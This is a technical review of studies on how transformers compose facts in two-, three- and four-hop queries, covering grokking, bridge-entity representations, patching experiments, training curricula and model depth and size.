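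### A circuit without grokking, and grokking without a circuit

He and colleagues also use the both-hop run as an example of a composing circuit that forms without a long delay. I think the run does contradict the phrase "only through grokking", with the reservation that they identified the circuit using the lens. It doesn't count against the explanation of grokking by storage requirements, which already predicts a shorter delay when two-hop queries are plentiful.

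He and colleagues draw much the same practical lesson: training can stop once the model has fitted its training data if that data includes enough two-hop queries, but may have to continue if it includes only a few. Long training is then a substitute for data, though a poor one in a standard transformer, where no amount of training has produced correct answers to OOD–OOD queries.

He and colleagues give an example in the other direction, the model with second-hop augmentation. Its accuracy on the OOD–OOD queries rose late, as in grokking, but they did not find the bridge in the middle layers using the lens. They call this "fake grokking" and say that the answer does not come through the bridge.

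That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design of the data. Suppose the model answers Rome to (Finn, friend, city). It has seen that Finn's friend is Dev and that Cara's friend, also Dev, lives in Rome. No two-hop training query starts with "Finn, friend", and because the graph is random, nothing else about Finn predicts Rome. Only Dev connects "Finn, friend" to Rome. A model that answers such queries with high accuracy must therefore be using Dev's identity in some form, even if the lens can't detect it in the layers that He and colleagues examined.

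It is also unclear what "not found" means for a fact the model knows. If each position reads only itself and earlier ones, as in GPT-2, the state at "friend" has to decode to "Dev" by the last layer, just as it does for the single fact. The bridge could still appear too late to count as intermediate, or appear earlier in a format that the lens can't read. He and colleagues don't specify in the text which position they examined.

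So the label "fake" is premature. The experiment does show that two models with similar accuracy can differ internally, and this difference had consequences when He and colleagues taught the models something new.

### Teaching new facts to a trained model

For this test, they gave existing entities 2,000 new facts, each with a relation that the entity did not already have. They then continued training on the new facts, 8,000 of the old ID facts, and all two-hop queries that those 8,000 old facts support. No training query used a new fact as a step.

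For example, the new facts might include (Ana, teacher, Ben) and (Cara, birthplace, Lima). The model that had grokked without augmentation could often give the city of Ana's teacher as soon as it had learned who her teacher was. It retrieved Ben and then his city, which it had already learned. But when asked for the birthplace of Eva's friend, it retrieved Cara but not her newly learned birthplace. The model with both-hop augmentation showed the same pattern. The "fake grokked" model learned the new facts but failed even on queries like the one about Ana's teacher.

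This result conflicts with one expectation in the 2024 paper. Wang and colleagues attributed the OOD failure to separate layers and suggested sharing weights between them as a fix. If both hops use the same weights, the second hop should be able to use Cara's birthplace once the model knows it. It could not, so storing a fact in shared weights is not enough to make it usable in the second hop. The result is still consistent with the other half of their explanation, because the model again failed on a second hop it had never practised.

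The additional training lasted 40,000 steps, against a million for the original OOD facts, but its training set was far smaller. If the 8,000 retained facts are a random sample, they support about 32,000 two-hop queries, for a total of about 42,000 examples, compared with 724,000 originally. With an unchanged batch size, 40,000 steps would cover the new set about as many times as the first 690,000 steps covered the old one. A stronger objection than the shorter training is that φ, the ratio of two-hop queries to facts, fell from 18 to about 4, and a low ratio slows generalisation. He et al. accept that further grokking might enable the model to compose the new facts, as might more training queries that use them.

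He and colleagues kept all three claims in the version published in July 2026. They restrict their findings to transformers with shared parameters, but the abstract doesn't mention this.

### Synthetic facts added to Wikipedia questions

If more data can replace longer training, one could try adding data, as Abramov and colleagues did for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions built from Wikipedia where they estimated φ at about 0.5. Writing more questions about the same facts helps only up to a point. They show that the two-hop ratio in a large random graph can't exceed the average number of facts per entity, and real knowledge graphs have few facts per entity. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini generate new facts as well as new questions.

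They aimed for a φ above 3.6, which they treat as the minimum for slow grokking, but 3.6 is only the lowest ratio that Wang and colleagues tried.

The questions were of two kinds. Comparison questions ask whether two places are in the same country, and Abramov and colleagues expanded these from 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. Composition questions, such as one about the nationality of somebody's mother, went from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions. They then trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model from random weights for up to 300,000 steps. These are their results when the facts are given as short triples, from the best of three runs:

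| Training data and test split | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, OOD | 59% | 3% |
| With synthetic data, ID | 100% | 93% |
| With synthetic data, OOD | 96% | 7% |

The headline accuracy of "95-100%" is for the comparison task. On composition with out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, the augmented model is wrong 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between the two tasks on random graphs, so the limit on composition persists with Wikipedia questions.

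Even the 96% on comparison questions can't show composition in the sense used here, because those questions have no bridge entity. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would score about 50% if the two are equally common, as Abramov and colleagues intended. The unaugmented model's 59% isn't far above that.

There are also only five countries, and a place's country is often clear from its name. Examples include "Paris Louvre Museum", "Long Lake, East Ferris, Ontario" and "Montreal Lake, Saskatchewan". A model trained from scratch can learn that Ontario is in Canada from other places with "Ontario" in their names. It could then classify a place without using, or even storing, the fact about that place. Wang and colleagues' random graph has no such clues. A fair test would replace the place names with arbitrary ones and measure how much of the 96% remains.

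Abramov and colleagues define OOD questions in two ways, and only the first ensures that the facts were taught only in isolation. Under that definition, which matches the usage here, the facts appear in training but never as part of a reasoning path. When they describe the evaluation, OOD means "entirely new combinations" of entities and relations, which could include new pairings of facts already used in other reasoning paths. The 7% score on OOD composition suggests that the stricter definition applied there. They interpret the 93% score on ID composition as memorisation of patterns seen in training. They did not look inside the model for a bridge entity, and left such analysis to later work.

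The claim that false additions help has the least support. It could be true, because every fact in a synthetic knowledge graph is invented, and a network can learn to chain invented facts as long as the questions agree with them. But Abramov and colleagues did not compare a model trained on true additions with one trained on false ones, and they don't report how many of their additions were false. For the comparison facts, they prompted for real locations in real countries.

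The experiment also cannot show that φ caused the improvement. OOD accuracy rose late in training with the augmented data but not with the original comparison data. However, the augmented set also had eight times as many facts and over 130 times as many questions. Isolating φ would require keeping the same 1,000 facts and varying only the number of questions about them.

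## Withholding facts from one position at a time

Wang and colleagues concluded that a standard transformer stores OOD facts only in its lower layers. If so, an OOD fact should work as the first hop of a query but fail as the second. Ye and colleagues tested this with queries that mix the two kinds of fact, then removed particular facts from particular positions in the training data to see what each position requires. As predicted, OOD facts worked in the first position and failed in the second. But the success in the first position came very late in training and depended on what else the model had trained on, and Ye and colleagues called it "illusory".

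### Three phases of learning

Their graph and training data have the same dimensions as in Wang and colleagues' main run, with 38,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and 273,600 two-hop training queries (φ = 7.2). They list 3,000 test queries of each type. (For OOD–OOD queries this number is puzzling. Each of the 2,000 OOD facts leads to an entity that has one OOD fact of its own on average, so the whole graph should contain only about 2,000 such queries. It hardly matters, because accuracy on them never rises.)

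Training went through three phases, shown here with queries from the six-person world:

| Type | Example | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID–ID | city of Eva's friend | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| OOD–ID | friend of Finn's friend | fails | fails | succeeds |
| ID–OOD | city of Cara's friend | fails | fails | fails |
| OOD–OOD | city of Finn's friend | fails | fails | fails |

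In the first phase, the model memorises its training data. The second phase is the grokking that Wang and colleagues described. The third phase is new and takes longer than the second, which may be why Ye and colleagues allowed up to three weeks for a training run.

Zhang and colleagues found the same order on their own graph. Their model's accuracy on OOD–ID queries rose above 80%, while ID–OOD and OOD–OOD accuracy stayed near chance for all 3.5 million steps. Each of their four processors handled 1,024 examples per step, so the run made more than 45,000 passes over the training data, about 14 times as many as Wang and colleagues' longest run. More repetition of the same data therefore doesn't fix the failure on the second hop.

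Ye and colleagues' experiment with three-hop queries suggests that the failure is not limited to the last step of a query, where the model has to produce its answer. They used a smaller graph of 1,000 entities, with 8,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and 120,000 training queries that each chained three ID facts. The model learned to answer unseen queries of this kind. Of the seven types that contain at least one OOD fact, only the type with an OOD fact first and two ID facts after it improved much. The model also failed when the middle fact was OOD, even if the last fact was ID, so the problem affects both positions after the first.

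### Chaining facts that the model never saw on their own

Ye and colleagues removed all single facts from the training data and left only the two-hop queries. In the six-person world, the model would then see seven queries with their answers but never the statement that Eva's friend is Cara. Their model still learned to answer unseen ID–ID queries, and it learned much sooner when they added the ID facts back.

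A model can do this through the kind of substitution Chang and colleagues describe, using one shared state for "Ben, friend" and "Eva, friend". That state stands for Cara, although no training example has linked it to her name. A model could therefore succeed on ID–ID queries without being able to state either of the facts it is supposedly combining. In the standard set-up the model can state them, but the test score doesn't depend on that ability.

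Ye and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the state at "friend", which single facts and two-hop queries share. Training on single facts forces this state into a region from which the last layers can produce "Cara". As a result, states for the same entity are already close together when the model starts learning to use them.

They checked this by withholding some ID facts from the single-fact data while keeping the two-hop queries that use them. Suppose the training data includes the facts that Eva's friend's friend is Dev and that Ben's friend is Cara, but not who Eva's friend is. Given "Eva, friend", the model should produce "Cara" if the query and the single fact share a representation. The trained model recovered the withheld facts, starting when it began to answer unseen ID–ID queries.

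### Barring a fact from the second position

Ye and colleagues then took a set of ID facts and removed every training query that used one of them as its second hop. The same facts could still appear as first hops. The model failed on the test queries that needed one of these facts as the second hop, and its performance on all other queries was unaffected.

The first version of this experiment used training data with no single facts. The model's failure there isn't surprising, because if (Cara, city, Lima) never appears alone or as a second hop, no training example gives "Lima" as the answer to a question about Cara's city. A more informative version restored the single facts. The model now saw (Cara, city, Lima) as a separate statement and could complete it correctly, and it also trained on queries that used Cara as the bridge to her friend. It still could not give the city of anyone whose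 friend was Cara.

"Query-level training match" requires the training data to contain some query that ends in the same fact as the test query, from any starting entity. The model doesn't have to see the test query itself, though the name suggests it does. For example, if Ben and Eva have the same friend, a model that has seen that Ben's friend lives in Lima can work out where Eva's friend lives.

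The ID and OOD labels obscure this because each label applies to a whole fact. A barred fact is practised in the first position but not in the second, and the model handles it accordingly. Recording the two positions separately would describe the training data better.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether more training on a fact in the second position helps. They stopped training partway through and grouped the second-hop facts by how often they had appeared in that position. Accuracy was higher for the facts that had appeared more often. This is weaker evidence than the barring experiment, because a fact about Cara appears often as a second hop when many entities lead to Cara, so the model is also trained more on reaching her, not only on using the fact about her.

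Zhang and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment gives a fairly direct answer to why knowing the fact doesn't help. They stopped one position from attending to another in three neighbouring layers at a time. For a single fact such as "Dev, city", they stopped "city" from attending to "Dev". Accuracy fell sharply when they did this in the lower layers but barely changed in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop queries, they stopped the second relation from attending to the position of the first relation, where the bridge is. Blocking attention in the lower layers made almost no difference, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

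The network therefore looks up Dev's city in different layers depending on whether Dev is a word in the input or the result of an earlier lookup. This is the same two-stage circuit, and training the first kind of lookup doesn't train the second. Venuto and Venuto later removed the failure by presenting single facts in another format, so the failure comes from the training data as well as the architecture.

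### How seldom an ordinary test includes an unpractised second hop

The barring experiment raises the question of how many test queries behind all the earlier ID–ID scores needed a second hop that the model had never practised. At φ = 7.2, the average ID fact is the second hop of 7.2 training queries, but the number varies from fact to fact.

The spread follows from how the experimenters build the graph. A fact about Cara can be a second hop once for every ID fact that leads to Cara. There are 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 entities, so 19 lead to the average entity. Each fact chooses its object at random, which makes these numbers vary roughly as a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. Zhang and colleagues' histograms for their own graph show about the expected picture, with a bell-shaped spread around 20 when OOD facts are included. The training set then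 contains a random 38% of all ID–ID queries. A random 38% of a Poisson count with a mean of 19 is again a Poisson count, with a mean of 7.2. So the probability that a given fact appears exactly k times as a second hop is

P(k) = e^(−7.2) × 7.2^k / k!

For k = 0 this gives 0.00075. Of the 38,000 ID facts, only about 28 never appear as a second hop.

The same proportion holds for the test queries, so about two of the 3,000 held-out ID–ID queries should end in an unpractised fact. A model that could not use such facts at all could still score above 99.9%. Even at φ = 3.6, the lowest ratio that Wang and colleagues tried, the estimate is about 1,040 unpractised facts, and such a model could score 97%.

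A perfect ID–ID score is almost no evidence that a model can use a fact it knows from elsewhere as a second hop. In nearly every ID–ID query, the model has already produced the same answer from the same bridge and relation, several times on average, and only the route to the bridge is new. Ye and colleagues test this ability with ID–OOD queries and barred facts, and the model fails on both.

### Transplanting a bridge from one query to another

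The first hop still needs explaining. Ye and colleagues' cross-query semantic patching can show whether the model goes through Dev when it correctly names the friend of Finn's friend. In the earlier example of the method, the transplanted bridge came from a practised fact, but here it comes from (Finn, friend, Dev), which the model has only ever seen alone.

The test needs a second query to receive the bridge, and (Eva, friend, friend) will do. Its bridge is Cara and its answer is Dev. The procedure is as follows:

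1. Run the model on (Finn, friend, city) and save the layer 5 vector at "friend". If the model has found Finn's friend, this vector represents Dev.
2. Run the model on (Eva, friend, friend) and stop after layer 5. The vector at the first "friend" should represent Cara.
3. Replace that vector with the saved one and leave all the others as they are. Eva is still in the input, and the last token still asks for a friend.
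4. Let layers 6 to 8 finish the computation, and read the answer.

Dev's friend is Ben, so the swap succeeds only if the model answers "Ben". If it answers "Dev", the transplant may have had no effect, since that was the original answer. Any other name would show that the swap disturbed the computation without carrying over a usable bridge. The model has practised the second hop, from Dev to Ben, in the query about Cara's friend's friend. If the receiving query had ended in "city", the second hop would have been from Dev to his city, which the model has not practised, and the test would have failed for that unrelated reason.

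Ye and colleagues tried such swaps on many pairs of queries, at every layer and position. The swaps worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and the researchers used layer 5 at that position as the reference point for their other measurements. This pattern appeared with bridges from ID facts in the second phase, and with bridges from both ID and OOD facts in the third. The model could therefore use a bridge from an isolated fact for the second hop of a query about somebody else.

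They did not patch bridges from OOD facts in the second phase, when OOD–ID queries still fail, so their results can't show when these bridges became usable. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own version of the test, which replaces a state with another state for the same entity. For example, the state for Dev from "Finn, friend" should be able to replace the one in (Cara, friend, friend), and the model should still answer "Ben". Swaps with states from OOD facts began to work later than swaps with states from ID facts, and their success rate rose along with OOD–ID accuracy.

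### Readable without use, and use without readability

With the logit lens, the bridge appears to become available at a very different point. Ye and colleagues applied the lens to the layer 5 state at the first relation in two ways. Direct reading converts the state into vocabulary scores immediately. What they call full-run probing puts the state into a randomly chosen query, lets the remaining layers process it, and reads the result at the end. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method produced the right bridge.

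| Bridge comes from | Method | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID fact | direct reading | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| OOD fact | direct reading | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| ID fact | full run | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| OOD fact | full run | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Hardly any swaps succeed in the first phase, and the high figures for ID facts in that phase are not evidence of composition. Training on single facts makes the bridge readable whether or not later computation uses it.

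Ye and colleagues make the same argument about OOD facts in the second phase, when the model answers ID–ID queries but not OOD–ID queries. They claim that readability does not differ significantly between the two sources at this stage. That is fair for the full run, at 99.9% against 98.6%, but direct reading gives 98.8% against 81.3%. This gap also closes in the third phase, when the model starts to answer OOD–ID queries, so readability is somewhat more related to use than they suggest. Their main point still holds, because a model that used every readable bridge would already answer most OOD–ID queries in the second phase.

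In another experiment, Ye and colleagues found the opposite dissociation. They trained a model on the OOD facts and the two-hop queries but left out the ID facts. When asked for those ID facts early in training, the model got some right, which means that the bridge in the corresponding queries was in a form that the model could output as a name. This accuracy soon fell, while accuracy on unseen ID–ID queries kept rising. By the end, the bridge states worked well for the second hop, but the model could no longer output them as the entity's name.

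Johnston and colleagues found no bridge with their probes, and He and colleagues found none with the lens in their "fake grokked" model. Both groups may have missed bridges of this kind.

### What the clusters add

If the name of the bridge is a poor guide, another test is whether the network represents the same bridge in the same way each time. When several facts lead to Cara, each produces its own layer 5 vector at the first relation. The upper layers learn from training queries how to use some of these vectors, and what they learn will carry over to the other vectors only if those are similar enough to the ones used in training.

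Ye and colleagues measure this by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each bridge entity has a cluster centre, which is the average of its vectors from ID facts. The ID cohesion score is the average similarity between those vectors and their centre. The OOD alignment score is the average similarity between the vectors from OOD facts and the same centre.

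In the first phase, the vectors for one entity point in scattered directions. During the second phase, ID cohesion rises together with accuracy on ID–ID queries. OOD alignment starts to rise later and tracks accuracy on OOD–ID queries. The scores therefore distinguish the three phases, while readability does not. They also suggest why the third phase comes after the second: the upper layers can already go from Cara to her city, but the vectors from isolated facts still have to be brought into the format those layers have learned to use.

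A weakness of both scores is that they compare each vector only with others for the same entity. If all the vectors in the network moved towards one common direction, both scores would rise without Cara becoming any easier to tell from Dev. Zhang and colleagues' swaps are better evidence, because a state that did not identify the right entity could not lead to the right answer. The researchers also found that two entities have more similar states if the facts leading to them come from overlapping sets of entities or use overlapping relations. The clusters therefore seem to reflect each entity's place in the graph.

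Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model design with 1.5 billion weights, on the same data. It went through the same three phases, though its accuracy on OOD–ID queries fluctuated a lot. ID cohesion no longer rose in step with ID–ID accuracy, which Ye and colleagues take to mean that a larger model can form consistent bridges early and then need more training to learn the second hop. But OOD alignment closely followed every swing in OOD–ID accuracy, as one would expect if the model has already learned the second hop and only the format of the bridge holds it back.

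The evidence that clustering is necessary consists mostly of such correlations. Nobody in these studies deliberately scattered a cluster while leaving everything else intact, though two changes to the training data come closest to doing so.

The first experiment left out the ID facts as single statements but kept the OOD facts and the two-hop queries. Accuracy on OOD–ID queries stayed near chance. The model learns from the OOD facts to turn "Finn, friend" into the name "Dev". It learns from the two-hop queries to turn "Cara, friend" into a state that leads to Dev's friend, but that state need not be related to Dev's name. When the ID facts are included, the same state at "Cara, friend" has to produce Dev's name for the single fact and support the second hop for the query, which links the name to the state used for the second hop.

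The second change was to the proportion of ID to OOD facts, with the total number of facts held constant. OOD–ID accuracy and OOD alignment rose together when 80% of the facts were ID, but both stayed low at 50% and 30%. All three models succeeded on ID–ID queries. Ye and colleagues explain that ID facts must be dominant for the vectors from OOD facts to join the ID clusters, and they name frequent exposure to single facts as the driving force.

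However, they didn't vary exposure itself, and the runs differ in other ways. They report that φ was the same in all three runs but don't give its value. If each entity has 20 facts, as in their main graph, φ can't have been the usual 7.2, because with 30% ID facts an entity has only six ID facts on average and φ can't exceed 6. At any constant φ, the training data also includes a larger share of all possible ID–ID queries as ID facts become rarer. With φ at 5, for example, that share would be 31% in the first run and 83% in the last. The experiment shows that OOD–ID success depends on the make-up of the training data, but it doesn't show which feature is responsible or whether longer training would have made up for it.

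### Is success with an OOD first hop an illusion?

Ye and colleagues say the model "cheats" on OOD–ID queries by reusing representations that ID facts have shaped, and so doesn't truly generalise. On their account, the ID facts give the bridge a format linked to the entity's name, and the states from OOD facts gradually take on the same format. The second hop then works on those states, although the model has learned no general rule for using isolated facts in combinations.

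This is a reasonable account of how the model succeeds, but it doesn't imply that the model takes a shortcut that avoids the bridge. As with the "fake grokked" model, only the isolated fact that Finn's friend is Dev connects Finn to the right answer. In the patching experiments, the state that the model computes from "Finn, friend" can replace another state for Dev without changing the answer, and when it replaces a state for Cara, the answer changes to fit Dev. By the causal standard, this is composition, and part of the evidence comes from Ye and colleagues' own test.

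Clustering is also a poor reason to fault the model. Any system that finds a person from one description and then looks up another fact about them needs a shared representation of that person, whichever description it started from. A network has such a representation if it represents Dev the same way after "Cara, friend" as after "Finn, friend".

The verdict is better supported as a claim about systematicity, the ability to use a known fact in any position. The first position barely tests this ability, because "Finn, friend" occupies the same two places in the single fact and in the query, and the network performs the same computation on it in both. The isolated fact never has to take on a new role. When it does, as Dev's city does in the query about Cara's friend, the model fails. OOD–ID success would be illusory as evidence that the model can use isolated facts wherever they are needed.

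Even so, the shared beginning of the two inputs can't fully explain OOD–ID success. It is there from the first training step, but OOD–ID success comes long after ID–ID success. Between the two, the bridge from an OOD fact is mostly readable and the network can already perform the second hop, but the second hop can't yet use the bridge in the form it takes. The network has to change how it represents isolated facts, and no training example directly trains it to do this. Weight decay may favour a single format for each entity over two, although nobody has tested that here.

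Other descriptions of the same result are milder. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) call the third phase "cross-distribution generalization" in the abstract of *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, the conference version of the study. Venuto and Venuto call it partial cross-distribution generalisation, which seems about right. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) concludes that standard transformers tend to solve two-hop tasks by a shortcut, but its theoretical analysis uses a simplified model with uniform attention, and its training data include extra examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Its conclusion may therefore not apply to a model trained on hundreds of thousands of two-hop queries.

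How much the third phase matters outside these experiments depends on whether ordinary training data resemble the favourable mixture. Ye and colleagues argue that they do, because connected facts are probably more common than isolated ones in large text collections and most entities appear in rich contexts, but they don't measure this. The nearest figure is Abramov and colleagues' estimate of about 0.5 for φ in a set of Wikipedia questions, far below 7.2, though a question set differs from the text a language model trains on.

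## How chain length, amount of data and model size affect composition

Given enough training, transformers can compose two practised facts. For a longer chain, the network has to fit more sequential lookups into the same layers, and the training data have to cover far more possible queries. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured both effects for chains of two, three and four facts. Their models learned every length, but in one of their two worlds the four-hop task required 100 times as many training queries as the two-hop task.

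### A world arranged in tiers

The larger world has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The people are divided into five tiers of 100. Each person below the top tier has one fact for every relation, and each fact links them to a random person in the next tier up. All queries start in the bottom tier, so a four-hop query ends in the top one. The smaller world has 250 people and ten relations.

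The training data are in simple English. Each person has a profile listing their facts, and a two-hop query reads "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Every name is a single token, and the model must answer straight away. Yao and colleagues mainly used the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers, trained it from random starting weights, and averaged the results of three runs. For each chain length k, they trained a model on all the profiles and a random sample of the k-hop queries, then tested it on up to 3,000 of the remaining queries.

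Every fact appears in the training queries under this split, so the test queries are the longer equivalents of ID–ID queries. The tiers also give each fact a fixed position. A fact about somebody in the bottom tier is always a first hop, and a fact about somebody in the second tier is always a second hop. The test queries therefore never use a fact in a position where the model hasn't practised it, which is where the standard transformers of Ye and colleagues failed. High accuracy here is evidence that a model can combine practised facts in new ways, but it doesn't show whether a model can combine facts taught in isolation.

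### How much data each extra hop requires

The two-hop models trained on 20,000 queries in the large world and 4,000 in the small one, and both scored above 99%. With the same numbers of queries, the three- and four-hop models scored below 6%. Yao and colleagues then multiplied the number of queries by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%.

| World | Hops | Possible queries | Training queries that sufficed | Share of possible queries | Test accuracy |
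|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% | 99.8% |
| Small | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% | 99.9% |
| Small | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% | 96.4% |
| Large | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Large | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| Large | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

The change from failure to success is abrupt. In the large world, the model scored 6.3% after training on a million four-hop queries, so training on each fact in an average of 500 queries was not enough.

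Yao and colleagues describe the growth in required data as exponential in k. But they tested only three chain lengths, which is few for fitting a curve, and their two-hop figures are only upper bounds because they tried no smaller sets. The three- and four-hop thresholds lie between the largest amount of data that failed and the smallest that worked, so the growth from three hops to four can only be given as a range. In the large world, the required data grew by 5 to 20 times, while the number of possible queries grew 20 times. In the small world, the required data grew by 2 to 10 times, while the number of possible queries grew 10 times. The required data therefore grow steeply, but not quite as fast as the number of possible queries.

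No single value of φ is enough for all chain lengths. In the large world, the sufficient training sets contain about 5 queries per fact for two hops, 33 for three and 250 for four.

To find out why longer chains need so much more data, Yao and colleagues kept the chain at four hops and reduced the number of relations that could appear in the first two positions. With only one relation allowed in each position, the model learned the task from 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the number of possible relation combinations matters more than the number of facts in the chain.

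But that experiment doesn't fully separate the two. If the first two relations never vary, each starting person always leads to the same person two tiers up, so the network can treat those two hops as one fixed step or merge them into the third. The restricted task also has 40,000 possible queries, the same number as the two-hop task. It may be easier because it has fewer combinations, needs fewer lookups, or both.

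The thresholds may also depend on training time. All runs stopped after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops in the large world, while the 2024 grokking run needed about 700,000 steps to master its two-hop queries. Here too, models learned faster with more data. With 400,000 three-hop queries, the model reached 100% by step 5,000, when the model with 200,000 queries was still at about 10%. The table therefore shows how much data is enough in a fairly short run. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, so the minimum for a very long run could be lower.

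### Finding the intermediate people

In the three-token queries of the earlier experiments, the bridge appears at the first relation. That can't happen here, because "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" names both relations before the person the chain starts from.

Yao and colleagues trained linear probes on the states at every layer and position of the four-hop model trained on two million queries, looking for the three intermediate people, or bridge entities. The probes could reliably recover all three and the answer only at the last position, just before the answer.

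They then used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on these entities. They paired each query with another that differed in only one of the people reached along the chain. They copied the state at the last position from the second query's run into the first's, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first bridge had the most effect in layer 1 and little in higher layers. Changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect in later layers.

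This is good evidence that the network works through the chain in order. It is a weaker test than the swaps of Ye and colleagues, because it doesn't check for the answer that the transplanted person implies, but it helps to exclude one partial shortcut. With two million training queries, roughly nine in ten held-out queries end in a three-hop chain that the model has already seen in a query starting from a different person. A model could store those endings whole and perform only one lookup before them. But the second and third bridges had their own effects in successive layers, which shouldn't happen in such a model.

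### Why depth grows with the number of hops

A standard transformer runs each layer only once, so a network that uses one block of layers per lookup needs k blocks, in the right order, to follow a chain of k facts.

A network could use fewer layers by storing pairs of hops as single entries, for example the teacher of each person's instructor. In the large world, it could then answer a four-hop query with two lookups, but it would need two tables of 40,000 entries instead of four tables of 2,000.

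Yao and colleagues measured the effect of depth in the small world, using the amounts of data that had been sufficient for 12 layers:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The model needed three layers to score above 90% on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five layers on four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and a shallower model might reach the same score with longer training. Shallower models are unlikely to score lower because they have fewer weights, since even two layers of this width have about 14 million, far more than they need to store 80,000 answers. Looping also adds depth, by applying the same layers repeatedly.

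They also prove a lower bound on depth. The relations come before the starting person's name, so the network processes them without information about who that person is. The four positions from the name onwards can receive information about the relations only through attention. A network with L layers, H attention heads per layer, and vectors of d numbers stored at p bits each can pass at most 4LHdp bits to these positions.

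This has to be enough to distinguish all the mappings, from starting people to answers, that a chain of k relations can produce. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains produce at least 1.5^k different mappings. Telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LHdp must be at least k/2, which gives

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that where the network directs its attention doesn't depend on the starting person. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way such dependence would help, but they leave open whether the result holds without this assumption. The bound is also for the worst case, so a network may need fewer layers for other relations. The chain can't be longer than the number of entities minus two.

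The bound is far too weak to explain the measurements. For vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million hops. The bound does show that depth must eventually grow in proportion to k if the width stays fixed. The evidence for roughly one extra layer per hop comes from the depth experiment and the patching.

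### Training on short chains first

Shorter queries can reduce the number of longer queries a model needs in training, but only if the model sees the shorter ones first. Yao and colleagues tried a curriculum that starts with two-hop queries, then adds three-hop queries and finally four-hop queries. In the large world, this reduced the number of four-hop queries needed from two million to 100,000, and three-hop queries from 200,000 to 40,000.

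These savings don't count the shorter queries. The four-hop curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop queries. Its total of 232,000 is still about a ninth of two million. The three-hop curriculum used 72,000 queries in total, about a third of the original number. In the small world, the four-hop total fell from 80,000 to 44,000.

The order of the training queries makes most of the difference. When Yao and colleagues mixed the same shorter queries into the training data from the start, with the same total number of steps, the four-hop model in the large world still needed two million four-hop queries. With one million, it scored 7.2%. They excluded test queries that contained one of the shorter training queries, to prevent the model from answering by recalling part of the chain.

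Patching at successive stages of training suggests why the order matters. Without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three bridges all emerged around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the network built the first lookup in the first stage, the second in the second stage and the third in the last. A correct four-hop answer depends on all the lookups working together, so learning just one does little to help a network that starts with four-hop queries. If it starts with two-hop queries instead, the early lookups improve its answers as it builds them.

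Even with the curriculum, the amount of data required grows with chain length. In the large world, the four-hop task needed two and a half times as many four-hop queries as the three-hop task needed three-hop queries.

### When a larger model does worse

Larger models did not need less data. Yao and colleagues trained two larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million weights, once each on the small world. With 40,000 four-hop queries, the smallest model scored 9.2%, the medium one 10.2% and the large one 11.0%. With 80,000 queries, all three scored above 96%. Similarly, extra layers only made learning faster in the 2024 grokking study.

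In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Xinyi Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion weights on incomplete knowledge graphs and tested them on the missing facts. Above a certain size, larger models did worse on the test even though they fitted the training data better.

Their main synthetic graph has 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 100,000 triples. It follows 50 hidden rules that each derive one fact from a chain of two to four others. For example, the father of someone's father is their grandfather. The training data contain the basic facts and some of the derived ones. The model must then give a derived fact that it hasn't seen, such as who somebody's grandfather is. Unlike a two-hop query, this question doesn't name the relations to follow, so the model has to work out the rule from examples.

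Wang, Panda and colleagues measured accuracy and loss on 1,000 test questions. Accuracy is how often the model chose the right entity from ten options. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right entity, so lower is better. As model size increased, the loss first fell and then rose.

The size at which it turned depended on the graph. More triples, entities or relations moved it upwards, while the number of rules made little difference. Wang, Panda and colleagues relate the best size to what they call graph search entropy:

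H(G) = N (log λ + Hᵣ)

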